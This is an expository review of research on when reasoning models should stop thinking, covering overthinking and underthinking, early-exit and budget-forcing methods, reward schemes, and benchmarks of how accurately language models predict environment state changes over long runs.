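Caldarella and colleagues tested five models that reason about images as well as text (DualMind-VLM, MM-Eureka, ThinkLite-VL, VL-Rethinker and R1-VL) on six benchmarks of diagrams, visual mathematics and general questions about pictures. They also tested Qwen3 and InternS1 on text-only questions from AIME 2025 and from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four answer options each.

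For the image models, stopping at the first correct prefix would have raised accuracy by nearly 10 percentage points on average. The gains ranged from 3.9 points for DualMind-VLM on AI2D, a set of questions about school science diagrams, to 23.3 points for R1-VL on MathVision, a set of competition problems with figures. The table gives some of the accuracies in percent.

| Model | Benchmark | No reasoning | Full trace | Ideal stop |
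|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Eureka | AI2D | 82.1 | 82.8 | 87.8 |
| VL-Rethinker | MMStar | 62.7 | 63.0 | 76.7 |
| R1-VL | MathVerse | 26.2 | 52.8 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 |
| InternS1 | GPQA | 37.3 | 64.4 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 |
| InternS1 | AIME 2025 | 11.1 | 38.9 | 72.2 |

The gain from ideal stopping, shown by the gap between the last two columns, equals the harmful overthinking rate apart from rounding. The two are the same finding, because an ideal stop corrects exactly those traces in which the model reached the right answer and then changed to a wrong one.

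On some image benchmarks the models hardly needed to reason, as the first two rows show. The text models did need to, but they reasoned for much longer than necessary. Qwen3 wrote an average of 372.5 steps per AIME problem, and the ideal stop came after 29.9. The AIME figures are rough, however. Qwen3's percentages are all multiples of one twelfth and InternS1's are all multiples of one eighteenth, so they could come from as few as 12 and 18 traces, respectively.

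### Are the early answers lucky guesses?

Nobody can stop at the first correct prefix without the answer key, as Caldarella and colleagues acknowledge. Scoring with the key can also count a lucky guess as a solution. If a model's forced answers vary among 398, 408 and 418, and 408 is correct, the first 408 is counted as the point where the model had solved the problem, even if it was a guess. Five independent random guesses among four options would include the right one 76 percent of the time. Real forced answers are far from independent, since neighbouring prefixes share most of their text, but a longer trace still allows more lucky guesses.

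Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should produce more early correct answers on multiple-choice questions than on free-form ones, where a random answer is almost never right. But among the image questions that a model answered correctly at some prefix, the share whose final answer was wrong was higher for free-form questions (0.24) than for multiple choice (0.11).

This is a good argument against blind guessing but a weaker one against informed guessing, in which a model has narrowed a free-form answer to two or three candidates and switches between them. The two groups also contain different questions. If the free-form questions are harder, models will finish with wrong answers on more of them, whatever caused the early correct answers.

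The researchers also repeated the test with VL-Rethinker on MathVision, using different random seeds. Ranking the problems by the length of their first correct prefix gave much the same order each time, which would be unlikely if the lengths were due to luck alone. But the researchers assigned the maximum length to traces that never reached a right answer, so some of the agreement may only reflect which problems the model could solve at all.

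A more direct check is to ask for the answer several times at each cut. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with six open reasoning models and 963 questions. Each model wrote 16 traces per question. They cut every trace about every 256 tokens and had the model answer 16 times from each cut, so one lucky correct answer raises the accuracy at that point by only a sixteenth. The best stopping point is the earliest cut with the highest accuracy.

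| Benchmark | Reasoning tokens after the best point | Accuracy lost by continuing to the end |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 to 2026 | 57.2% | 4.9 points |
| MATH-500 | 78.8% | 1.8 points |
| GPQA | 61.4% | 17.0 points |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 59.9% | 12.4 points |
| Average | 64.3% | 9.0 points |

These figures are partly due to luck, because the best of many noisy measurements tends to be too high. Guan and colleagues measured this effect by discarding some of the answers. The average loss was 11.07 points with 4 answers per cut, 9.87 with 8, 9.34 with 12 and 9.03 with all 16. These values closely fit 7.0 + 8.2/√n, where n is the number of answers per cut. If the pattern continued, the loss would level off near 7 points, although four averages allow only a rough extrapolation.

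Luck therefore accounts for some of the measured harm from overthinking, but not all of it. The tests differ most on AIME, where the one with a single answer per prefix gave a harmful rate of 33 percent for both text models and the one with 16 answers per prefix gave an average loss of about 5 points. The models, problems and measures also differ, but a lucky answer counts in full when it is the only one sampled and very little when it is one of 16.

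The pattern across question types also changes. The multiple-choice benchmark has the largest loss in Guan and colleagues' data, which is hard to reconcile with the reply about free-form questions. A model that leans toward each of four options in turn will look accurate when it leans toward the right one, no matter how many times it answers at that point.

### How a right answer turns into a wrong one

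Caldarella and colleagues collected 4,842 image-model traces with harmful overthinking and had another model, Qwen3.6-35B, compare the last correct prefix with the full trace. The judge assigned each case to one of three causes:

- A visual error means that the model misread or invented something in the picture. In one case it had counted six missing bricks correctly, then wrongly "noticed" two missing on the right and changed its answer to five.
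- A calculation error is a slip in arithmetic, algebra or units. One model had an angle of 65° and finished with 61° after a faulty new calculation.
- A logical error covers contradictions, detours and unsupported changes of answer. Asked which animal would decline if gulls disappeared, a model first gave krill, the right answer, and then switched to herring, although its own explanation said that herring would increase.

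Calculation errors were not the most common cause for any model on any benchmark, and their share was often below 10 percent. Visual errors reached 73.8 percent for ThinkLite-VL on MathVision, and logical errors reached 70.9 percent for R1-VL on MathVerse.

The logical category is broad because it includes any unsupported change, such as when a model guesses the right answer and then guesses again. The judge also had instructions to pick the best category even in ambiguous cases. The low share of arithmetic errors is therefore more informative than the exact split between the other two categories.

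### Promising ideas dropped too soon

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*, studied the opposite fault, which they called underthinking. They noticed that early reasoning models often jumped between approaches, using words such as "alternatively", and finished none of them. In one failed response, QwQ-32B-Preview had a workable idea within its first 411 tokens but went through 24 more ideas and 7,270 more tokens before guessing.

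The researchers used one language model to divide each response into "thoughts", stretches that follow a single approach. Two other models received the problem, a thought and the correct answer, and rated whether the thought could lead to that answer. A thought counted as correct if at least one of these two models gave it the top rating. By this standard, over 70 percent of the wrong responses contained a correct thought.

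The underthinking score measures how much of a wrong response comes after its first correct thought. If a wrong response has T tokens and its first correct thought ends at token T̂, its score is

1 − T̂/T,

and a response without a correct thought scores zero. The response above scores 1 − 411/7,681, or about 0.95. The average for a benchmark covers only the wrong responses. On the hardest MATH-500 problems it was 58.2 percent for QwQ-32B-Preview and 65.4 percent for the stronger DeepSeek-R1. On AIME 2024 the order reversed, with 65.0 percent for QwQ and 37.0 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 solved 73.3 percent of those 30 problems, so if it tried each one once, its score comes from only eight failures.

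These results depend heavily on the judges. In a check on 90 thoughts, the judges wrongly approved about 18 percent of the bad ones. If these errors were independent, a response with six bad thoughts and no good ones would have a 70 percent chance of appearing to contain a correct thought. Errors on the same problem are probably correlated, which would lower that figure, but many of the dropped ideas may still not have led to a correct answer. The judges were also different models and had the answer, so the original model might have been unable to carry through even an idea they rightly approved.

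Wrong responses were also much longer than right ones and switched approaches far more often. Difficulty alone could explain this, since hard problems lead to more switching and more errors. Wang and colleagues therefore lowered the scores of words that introduce a change of approach, for a set number of tokens after each new thought began. They report that accuracy improved on all their test sets without retraining. On the 60 problems they used to choose the settings, accuracy varied between 35.2 and 39.8 percent with no clear trend, so the benefit is probably modest.

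More recent evidence fits the same pattern and has a similar weakness. Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Know When to Stop*, counted phrases such as "let me try another way" and found them 4.1 to 4.3 times more often in wrong traces than in right ones. Wrong traces are longer, so they have more room for such phrases, but they also contained more recomputed numbers and more self-contradictions than right traces of similar length. Models still sometimes need to change their approach. The looping models in the maze experiments failed because they could not leave a bad path.

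### Information that ordinary sampling leaves unused

If models regularly pass a good stopping point, their own probabilities might still mark it. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, looked for such a signal with a variant of beam search:

1. The search keeps m partial traces and extends each with its 2m most likely next tokens. With m = 4, this gives 32 candidates.
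2. It scores each candidate by the average log-probability of all its tokens so far and keeps the best m.
3. When a candidate ends with the end-of-reasoning marker, the search saves it, and the model writes an answer from it.

Ordinary sampling uses only the probabilities for the next token. If the end marker has a 20 percent probability at a good stopping point, sampling continues past it four times out of five. The search can keep the branch that stops there if its whole text is more probable than the alternatives.

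On 100 MATH-500 problems, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 84 percent with ordinary sampling, using 3,419 tokens per response. With the search, it solved 92 percent using 2,609 tokens. A version that ranked branches only by the probability of their newest token used 2,129 tokens but solved 79 percent, so the accuracy gain came from averaging over the whole trace rather than from stopping early alone. As the search got wider, traces became shorter and accuracy rose, until both levelled off.

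The gain in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the comparison used sampling at temperature 1, and elsewhere in the same paper the unmodified model scores 91.6 percent on all 500 problems. The shorter traces are the more convincing result, although the search has to develop four traces in parallel to produce one.

Huang and colleagues then used a related search in training. They modified GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that has a model write several responses to a question and rewards those that do better than the group's average. In their version, called SAGE-GRPO, the search supplied two of the eight responses. After training, the models answered with ordinary sampling. The table gives accuracy and average response length on MATH-500.

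| Model | Before training | GRPO | SAGE-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.2%, 4,882 tokens | 83.6%, 3,907 | 84.8%, 2,915 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 91.6%, 3,871 tokens | 92.0%, 3,219 | 93.0%, 2,141 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.4%, 5,640 tokens | 93.6%, 4,470 | 95.0%, 3,015 |

On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B's token use fell from 18,342 to 10,052, and its accuracy slipped from 67.3 to 66.6 percent. The models could thus learn from traces they had found themselves to stop much sooner, with little or no loss of accuracy.

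The information may also exist inside a single run. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes research which found that a model's hidden states carry signals about whether its current answer is correct, but that models do not reliably use these signals to stop reasoning.

### Capping and extending a trace

The simplest way to change when a model stops reasoning is to use external code. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 reasoning traces, then controlled the length of its reasoning with a method called budget forcing. If a trace exceeded the limit, code inserted the end-of-reasoning marker, and the model had to answer from its reasoning so far. If the model was about to stop too early, code blocked the marker and wrote "Wait" instead.

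In one example, the model counts the letter r in "raspberry", gets 2 and tries to stop. After "Wait" is added, it rereads the word and finds the third r. On AIME 2024, extending the traces raised accuracy from 50.0 to 56.7 percent, which is two more problems out of 30. GPQA rose from 56.6 to 59.6 percent and MATH-500 from 92.6 to 93.0 percent. The benefit levelled off after six extensions, and blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often led the model into repetitive loops.

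*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that most or all of the apparent steady rise in accuracy with length in such experiments came from the capped runs. Cutting a trace short lowers accuracy, so a graph that starts with severe caps and ends with none will slope upward even if reasoning past the model's own stopping point adds nothing. Repeatedly adding "Wait" had an erratic effect, with s1's accuracy rising at the fourth "Wait" and falling at the fifth. The code adds "Wait" whether or not the answer so far is right, so it prompts a model to revise good answers as well as bad ones.

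A user or developer can also ask for a certain length in the prompt. Muennighoff and colleagues tried token limits, step limits, and general instructions to think for a short or long time. Budget forcing gave the best control because code enforces it, so it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

Commercial services offer similar controls as effort levels or reasoning budgets, and some models have a switch that turns reasoning off. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that LG's EXAONE-4.0, for example, has a chat mode and a reasoning mode, which its developers trained together. With such a switch, the user makes part of the stopping decision before the run begins.

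The right setting depends on the question. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) combines easy questions, where reasoning is mostly wasted, with hard ones that need it. Without a reasoning trace, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 97.4 percent on the easy questions but only 32.1 percent on the hard ones. The overall score is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low, so the model got 48.3 instead of the 64.8 an ordinary average would give. GPT-4.1 scored 97.1 percent on the easy questions and 21.7 percent on the hard ones, for an overall score of 35.4.

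### The most each kind of stop could achieve

Guan and colleagues used their measurements to calculate the best possible result for three ways of ending a trace. Routing decides before the run whether the model reasons in full or not at all. A fixed budget sets a token cap for each question. Early exit chooses a stopping point for each trace while the model is writing it.

For each strategy, they searched for the choices that gave the highest accuracy within a given average number of tokens. Plotting the best accuracy against the number of tokens gives a Pareto frontier, a curve along which accuracy can't improve without using more tokens. Full reasoning had an accuracy of 72.3 percent, and the table gives each token budget as a percentage of the tokens that full reasoning used.

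| Strategy | Budget that matches full reasoning | Highest possible accuracy | Budget for that accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | 71.4% | about 73% | 94.2% |
| Fixed budget per question | 35.0% | about 76% | 87.2% |
| Early exit per trace | 14.2% | about 81% | 58.6% |

Routing is the easiest to implement because it needs only a prediction from the question, but even perfect routing barely improves accuracy. Setting a separate budget for each question could save about two thirds of the tokens. Early exit has the most potential because the best stopping point varies even between traces for the same question. On average, the share of tokens after the best stopping point differed by about 20 percentage points between two such traces.

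These curves are upper limits, chosen with the answer key. Their order follows from the definitions, because early exit can reproduce any budget, and a budget can reproduce any routing decision by being zero or unlimited. Early exit also benefits most from lucky measurements, because it has the most points to choose from. The token counts leave out the computation needed to monitor the trace, which only early exit requires. Guan and colleagues tested one published method of each kind, and all three fell short of their limits.

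A common early-exit rule stops a reasoning trace once the answer has stayed the same for several steps. Caldarella and colleagues applied it to their image models. Waiting for five unchanged answers cut the average trace from 17.2 to 8.9 steps and lowered accuracy from 66.5 to 64.3 percent. Waiting for only two cut the average to 5.1 steps and accuracy to 63.2 percent. The rule stopped some traces before they had recovered from a wrong answer.

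Caldarella and colleagues also report that early stopping raised the harmful overthinking rate from 10.1 percent to 18.4 percent when traces were stopped after five unchanged answers, and to 14.1 percent after two. These increases are difficult to reconcile with their definition of the rate. Accuracy plus the harmful rate should equal the share of traces with a correct answer at some prefix, and shortening a trace cannot increase this share. Yet the sum rises from 76.6 to 82.7 percent with five unchanged answers. The reported loss of accuracy is therefore a safer finding than the rise in the harmful rate.

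### A second model that decides when to stop

*Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (Oh and Lee, 2026) trains a stopping rule for agents. An agent gets feedback between actions, but none during the short stretch of reasoning before each one. In the paper's system, StreamStop, a 1.7-billion-parameter model reads the main model's reasoning as it is generated, and every 16 tokens a small network attached to the smaller model decides whether to wait or stop. After a stop, the main model chooses its action from the reasoning so far.

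To train the network, Oh and Lee recorded complete traces and had the main model choose an action from many prefixes of each one. Stopping at checkpoint t earns

γᵗ if the action matches the one after full reasoning, and 0 otherwise,

where γ is a number slightly below 1. This is a practical version of the stopping rule in the thought MDP, with γ as the price of delay. With γ = 0.99, ten more checkpoints multiply the reward by about 0.90. If the chance of a match is 80 percent now, it must reach at least 88.5 percent by then to make waiting worthwhile.

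The table gives task success and reasoning tokens per episode for Qwen3.8-27B. In WebShop, the agent searches a simulated store for a product that fits a description. ScienceWorld, which Jeong and colleagues also used, simulates school science experiments.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 43.0%, 5,945 tokens | 52.1%, 45,380 tokens |
| No reasoning | 13.2%, none | 32.0%, none |
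| Most successful fixed budget | 39.0%, 3,348 | 50.1%, 12,562 |
| Stop when the action is stable | 31.7%, 2,082 | 48.1%, 17,868 |
| StreamStop, γ = 0.99 | 42.8%, 3,464 | 49.2%, 21,665 |

In WebShop, StreamStop used 42 percent fewer tokens than full reasoning with almost the same success. In ScienceWorld, a fixed budget did about as well as StreamStop with far fewer tokens, so the learned rule is not always worth its complexity.

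Every fixed budget lowered success on WebShop, which is also clear evidence of premature stopping. In one recorded decision, the agent was viewing a pair of shoes and first considered selecting size 8. Later in its reasoning, it noticed that the shoes probably did not match the request and went back to the search page. A fixed budget and two other early-exit methods stopped before that point and selected the size, while StreamStop waited.

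StreamStop learns to predict what the model would do after full reasoning, even if that is a mistake. Oh and Lee reduced this problem by training only on successful episodes. Still, the reward does not train the network to stop at a correct action that further reasoning would replace with a wrong one. With another model, Nemotron-3-Nano, StreamStop did slightly better than full reasoning (37.0 against 34.5 percent at its best setting). Oh and Lee suggest overthinking as the reason, but the difference is within the variation between runs.

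### Rewarding the parts of a trace separately

Training can target harmful overthinking more directly if it treats the steps that lead to the correct answer differently from the later steps that lead away from it. GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit. If a model reaches the correct answer of 408, reconsiders and ends with 418, GRPO penalises the correct work along with the later mistake.

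DASH, the method of Lee and colleagues, divides a trace at each point where the model states an answer, for example by writing "the answer is 408". During training, code compares each answer with the key. A segment that leads from a wrong answer to a right one gets positive credit, and a segment that leads to a wrong answer gets a penalty that grows toward the segment's end. Each repeated confirmation of a right answer earns less credit than the last. In the example, the text before 408 gets a small positive credit and the text between 408 and 418 gets a penalty. DASH uses only answers that the model writes unprompted, not forced guesses.

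Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model, with and without DASH and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks. The average rose from 55.65 percent before training to 56.95 with GRPO and 57.48 with GRPO and DASH. With DR-GRPO, a variant that removes a bias related to response length, adding DASH raised the average from 58.13 to 59.45 percent, although accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 50.3 to 47.5 percent. Adding DASH to GRPO helped two other models more, by 1.5 points for OLMO-3-think and 4.1 for Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

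DASH's correct traces were longer than those from plain GRPO and contained about twice as many contradictions that the model noticed and resolved (0.92 against 0.47 per trace), so DASH did not work by making the model reason less. A simple bonus for short correct answers pushed the model toward brevity, but the model's average accuracy was 56.88 percent, no better than with GRPO alone.

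## Tests of the results a model writes for itself

Stopping at the right moment helps little if the results in the trace are wrong. Each result a model writes for itself is a prediction of what follows from a step, and researchers can check these predictions wherever a program computes the true outcome. Text games and simulated business software work well for this because their code stores the complete state of a small world and updates it after every action.

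### How a next-state test works

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, built the first large test of this kind. They took 31 small text games, each about a scientific or everyday process, and made the code record the full state before and after every action. A state lists all objects with their properties and locations. This gave them 76,369 transitions from one state to the next, and they used 2,954 of these to test GPT-4. One transition works like this:

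1. A sink is off, and there is an empty cup in it.
2. The action is "turn on sink".
3. The game's code marks the sink as on. Because the water is now running, it also fills the cup.
4. GPT-4 reads the old state, the action and a description of the game's rules, and writes the new state.
5. Code compares this with the true new state. If GPT-4 has turned on the sink but left the cup empty, its prediction is wrong.

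GPT-4 correctly predicted at most 59.9 percent of the transitions that changed something. Its best scores were 77.1 percent when it had to predict only the direct effects of an action, such as the sink being on, and 49.7 percent for only the indirect effects, such as the cup filling. Many errors involved arithmetic or background knowledge, such as the temperature of an object or the aperture of a camera. Four of the researchers scored 80 percent on a sample where GPT-4 scored about 50 percent, but they had drawn that sample from the five games on which GPT-4 did worst.

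Wang and colleagues point out that with 59.9 percent accuracy per step, fewer than 1 percent of ten-step simulations would be correct at every step (0.599¹⁰ is about 0.6 percent). This assumes that every step changes something, that errors are independent and that none are later corrected. The experiment did not run ten-step simulations, because GPT-4 always received the true previous state. The model dates from early 2024 and is far weaker than today's models.

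### Predicting that nothing changes

In *RLVR-World*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same games. They first fine-tuned it on answers from DeepSeek-R1, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate predictions. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions on the test transitions.

| Model | State stays the same | State changes | Overall |
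|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B after fine-tuning | 38.9 | 24.2 | 32.9 |
| 1.5B after reinforcement learning | 83.7 | 33.8 | 63.2 |
| GPT-4 | 73.9 | 51.6 | 64.8 |

GPT-4's score of 51.6 percent is lower than its best score of 59.9 percent because it comes from a version of the test in which GPT-4 wrote only the changes to the state, not the whole state.

The small model nearly caught up with GPT-4 overall, mainly by learning to predict when the state stays the same. The averages in the table imply that about 59 percent of the test transitions leave the state unchanged. A program that copied the old state every time would therefore score about 59 percent, so an overall score in the low sixties is weak evidence that a model can work out what an action does.

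Much stronger models show the same divide on harder material. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) collects 400 tool calls from 167 simulated software systems, such as a booking calendar or a login service. The model reads the system's current state, the call and the code that runs the call, then writes the message the tool would return and a list of changes to the stored data. The code contains the system's rules, so the model needs no outside knowledge of the system.

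Seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, predicted the new state correctly in 99 to 100 percent of cases where nothing changed. Where something did change, they managed only 10 to 23 percent. Liu and colleagues also built a larger set with 100 cases for each number of changes:

| Changes to the stored data | Lowest-scoring model | Highest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
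| 0 | 98% | 100% |
| 1 | 53% | 81% |
| 2 | 22% | 39% |
| 3 | 0% | 30% |
| 5 | 1% | 6% |
| 7 | 6% | 24% |
| 12 | 0% | 10% |

Accuracy rises again at seven changes. In the original 400 cases, a similar rise came from calls that repeat one simple change many times, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. Difficulty therefore depends more on how many changes the model has to work out separately than on the total number of changes.

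Some of these cases are impossible. One call checks a login code and makes five changes, one of which records the exact time. Qwen3.5-397B found all five fields but wrote a time 34 seconds off, so its prediction counted as wrong. Values like this, which exist only once the program runs, appear in 23 to 28 percent of the failures with three or more changes. They cannot explain the rest. In another case, DeepSeek-V3.2 refused to mark a task as completed because it was "already completed", although the state in its prompt listed the task as in progress. (The true answer included the time of completion, so no model could have got this one fully right either.)

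Accuracy on state-changing calls was still only 19 to 25 percent with reasoning switched on, even though a reasoning trace might be expected to help a model follow code line by line. DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 10 to 19 percent, and no other model gained more than 2.5 points.

The wrong predictions were also hard to notice. Four of the models still wrote the tool's message exactly right in 50 to 64 percent of their failures with three or more changes. A model can thus write "updated successfully", as the real tool would, and be wrong about what the update did. In a self-directed loop, a reader of the trace would see the plausible message, and later steps would build on the wrong state.

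### Conditions that favour accurate predictions

Training a model on a particular environment can make its predictions of that environment's responses very accurate. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models in several text environments and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the real response exactly. With three examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 77 percent of the time in ALFWorld, a game about household chores, and 73 percent in ScienceWorld. Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model, reached 99.9 and 98.6 percent after training on 40,000 recorded runs from each game.

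These two games follow fixed rules, and the model received a full description of the starting state. The trained model did worse in more open-ended environments, scoring 79 percent in the WebShop store and 49 percent on StableToolBench, a collection of calls to software services, where every prompted model scored zero. Exact matching is a harsh standard for such services, since a response can be right in substance but worded differently.

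*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers a wider range of environments, including terminals, websites, phone apps and search engines. GPT-5.2 compares each prediction with the real output and rates it on five criteria, giving a score out of 100. It accepts any plausible time or process number, so the test is more lenient than one requiring an exact match. The team's own world model scored 58.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 58.3. These scores are ratings of quality, not the percentage of predictions that were right.

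Search was the hardest area, with a best score of 37.8. A model cannot derive today's search results from the text in front of it, but it can do much better when that text contains everything it needs. In one terminal session, the world model had seen a file's contents and later had to predict the output of a command that counts the file's bytes. It counted the text character by character, including the line breaks, and got the correct total of 53.

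The team also wrote programs that test predictions for specific features, such as an error message after an invalid command. GPT-5.4 passed 72.9 percent of these checks and Qwen's larger world model 67.1 percent. (The report's text ranks Qwen's model second, but its table puts it fourth.)

*Qwen-AgentWorld* reports one measurement that comes especially close to a self-directed loop. When the reasoning trace of an agent working in a real terminal contained an explicit prediction of what the terminal would do next, the researchers compared the prediction with what happened. A 35-billion-parameter model was right 69.9 percent of the time, and 78.3 percent after training to predict environments. In one task, the model had to set up a mailing list. Before the training, it assumed that the mail server would choose a delivery route and then check the recipient's address, and it tried useless fixes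 until time ran out. After the training, it correctly predicted the opposite order and fixed the right setting.

The two percentages may cover different turns, since each version of the model made predictions in its own runs. Even so, they suggest that more than a fifth of such predictions were still wrong after training. An agent in a terminal soon receives output that reveals a wrong prediction, but a model that reasons without tools has no such check.

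### When errors multiply

The ten-step estimate for GPT-4 is one case of a general formula. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a run in which every step is right with probability p, errors are independent and a single error ruins the run. The number of steps at which the chance of success has fallen to s is then about

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that is 99 percent accurate per step has an even chance of success (s = 0.5) over about 69 steps, and one that is 99.9 percent accurate has the same chance over about 693. A gain of 0.9 percentage points per step, which would barely show in a short test, makes the feasible run about ten times longer.

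Real errors often don't fit these assumptions. For example, they may cluster. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of all steps right. If its errors fall at random, 35 percent of ten-step runs have no errors. If it instead gets every step wrong in one tenth of the runs, the other 90 percent have no errors.

Some errors also do no harm. To test this, Li and colleagues had agents attempt tasks inside the world model, which predicts the response to each action. They then carried out the same actions in the real environment to see whether those actions still completed the task. The table shows averages over seven agents, with the trained Qwen2.5-7B as the world model.

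| Environment | Single-step accuracy | Success in the real environment | Success after replay | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 99.9% | 61.5% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| ScienceWorld | 98.6% | 45.4% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 70.6% | 99.5% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 79.1% | 30.2% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

In TextWorld, a set of text adventures, the formula predicts that only 3 percent of ten-step runs would be free of errors, yet the agents kept 92 percent of their success. Many of the supposed errors were different wordings of the same state, and the tasks were easy enough that the agents nearly always completed them. Single-step accuracy was higher in WebShop, but the agents kept a much smaller share of their success, so this measure ranks the two environments in the wrong order. If the world model invents a product that the real store does not sell, the agent's later choices are worthless.

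Outside information can stop errors from spreading. When Li and colleagues began the WebShop simulations with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The world model still wrote everything after that, but it was working from a real list of products.

A world model also needs training data that covers the kind of behaviour it will face. One trained only on GPT-4o's runs in ScienceWorld preserved 49 percent of the weaker GPT-4o-mini's success. Training on the same number of runs from four agents raised this to 81 percent. A capable agent rarely tries pointless actions, so its runs contain few examples of their results.

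At the other extreme, one recurring error can ruin nearly every run. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* describes a replay test with 100 ALFWorld tasks and 40 ScienceWorld tasks. The paper compares a prompted world model with an agentic one, which looks up rules and examples from recorded runs and keeps a separate record of the current state. Ordinary code checks each change before adding it to that record.

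| Environment | World model | Success inside the simulation | Success after replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Prompted | 97% | 3% |
| ALFWorld | Agentic | 88% | 85% |
| ScienceWorld | Prompted | 92.5% | 45% |
| ScienceWorld | Agentic | 87.5% | 60% |

In the real games, the same agent completed 93 percent of the ALFWorld tasks and 85 percent of the ScienceWorld tasks. The prompted world model thus made the tasks look easier than they were, and the success rate inside the simulation did not reveal this.

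In one ALFWorld run, the agent tried to put down a tissue box with the command "put", which this version of the game does not support. The prompted model reported that the box was in place and stayed consistent with that report for the rest of the run. The agentic model, which had records of 40 successful runs to learn the commands from, correctly predicted that nothing would happen. The agent then checked its inventory, asked for help and found the right command, "move". If the agent used "put" in most tasks, this one error about the command could account for much of the drop from 97 to 3 percent.

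A self-directed loop can likewise stay consistent with a false account, and so could RAP's search, in which the model itself predicted the block arrangements. Consistency within a trace is therefore poor evidence that its results are right.

### Errors that lead to more errors

The formula for H also assumes that accuracy stays constant during a run. To test this, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the user names a word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total. If "apple" is 12 and "river" is −7, the correct totals after "apple" and then "river" are 12 and 5.

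The researchers tested Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models from 4 to 27 billion, and had them answer without a reasoning trace. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. By turn 15, fewer than half of the runs by the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of errors. Larger models went considerably more turns without an error than smaller ones, although later turns required no more knowledge than the first.

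Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, even though errors in earlier totals were not counted again. The researchers judged each turn by the change from the previous total. If the model writes 15 instead of 12 and then adds −7 to get 8, the second turn counts as correct.

Accuracy might have declined because the growing length of the conversation made the task harder, or because the model's own errors prompted further errors. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length does some harm. But accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of errors increased. This is the self-conditioning effect. The conversation had the same number of turns each time, so the experiment is good evidence that the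 errors cause the effect.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that models make further errors after earlier ones because they are trained to continue text in the way that fits best. After a page of faulty sums, another faulty sum is a reasonable continuation. The self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described has a similar cause.

Larger models lasted longer because they made fewer errors to begin with, but inserted errors hurt them at least as much as they hurt smaller models. A plausible reason is that larger models are better at picking up patterns in their context, including bad ones.

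In this task, the model needs only the list and the latest total, so deleting older turns would remove most of the errors and length. That would not work for a proof or a program, where the model may need a result from much earlier.

Reasoning models, by contrast, did not lose accuracy because of earlier errors in the conversation, and they could carry out far more steps within a single answer. DeepSeek-V3 without a reasoning trace failed at as few as four additions, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, managed more than 100. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. These models are from 2025, and current ones are stronger.

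The results for single answers are direct evidence about self-directed loops, because the model writes every intermediate total itself. If GPT-5's figure is the length at which half its runs succeed, the formula gives an accuracy of about 99.97 percent per step. The true accuracy could be lower if the model corrected some of its mistakes. Either way, long chains of self-generated results can be reliable when each step is simple and it is always clear what to do next.

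It is less clear that reasoning protects a model from errors in the trace it is currently writing. The experiment inserted errors into earlier answers, and the model could recompute the total from scratch. Errors in a current trace can still do damage. In the looping experiments of Pipis and colleagues, a student model's repetitive trace trapped its stronger teacher. Inserting individual wrong results into a reasoning model's own trace, and varying their number and position, would measure the effect more directly.

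### Steps with no true next state

In most of these single-step tests, researchers choose the action and supply an accurate state or history. A model in a self-directed loop picks its own steps and reads its own earlier results. It may do better than in the tests, because it can split a hard step into easy ones or avoid it. It may also do worse, because it often has to piece together the current state from remarks scattered over thousands of words.

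The researchers also decide how often each kind of step occurs. Three quarters of the original *EnvSimBench* cases change the stored data, and half of all cases make three to six changes. A mathematical trace might contain hundreds of easy additions and one hard substitution. The low scores on state-changing calls therefore do not estimate how often results in ordinary traces are wrong.

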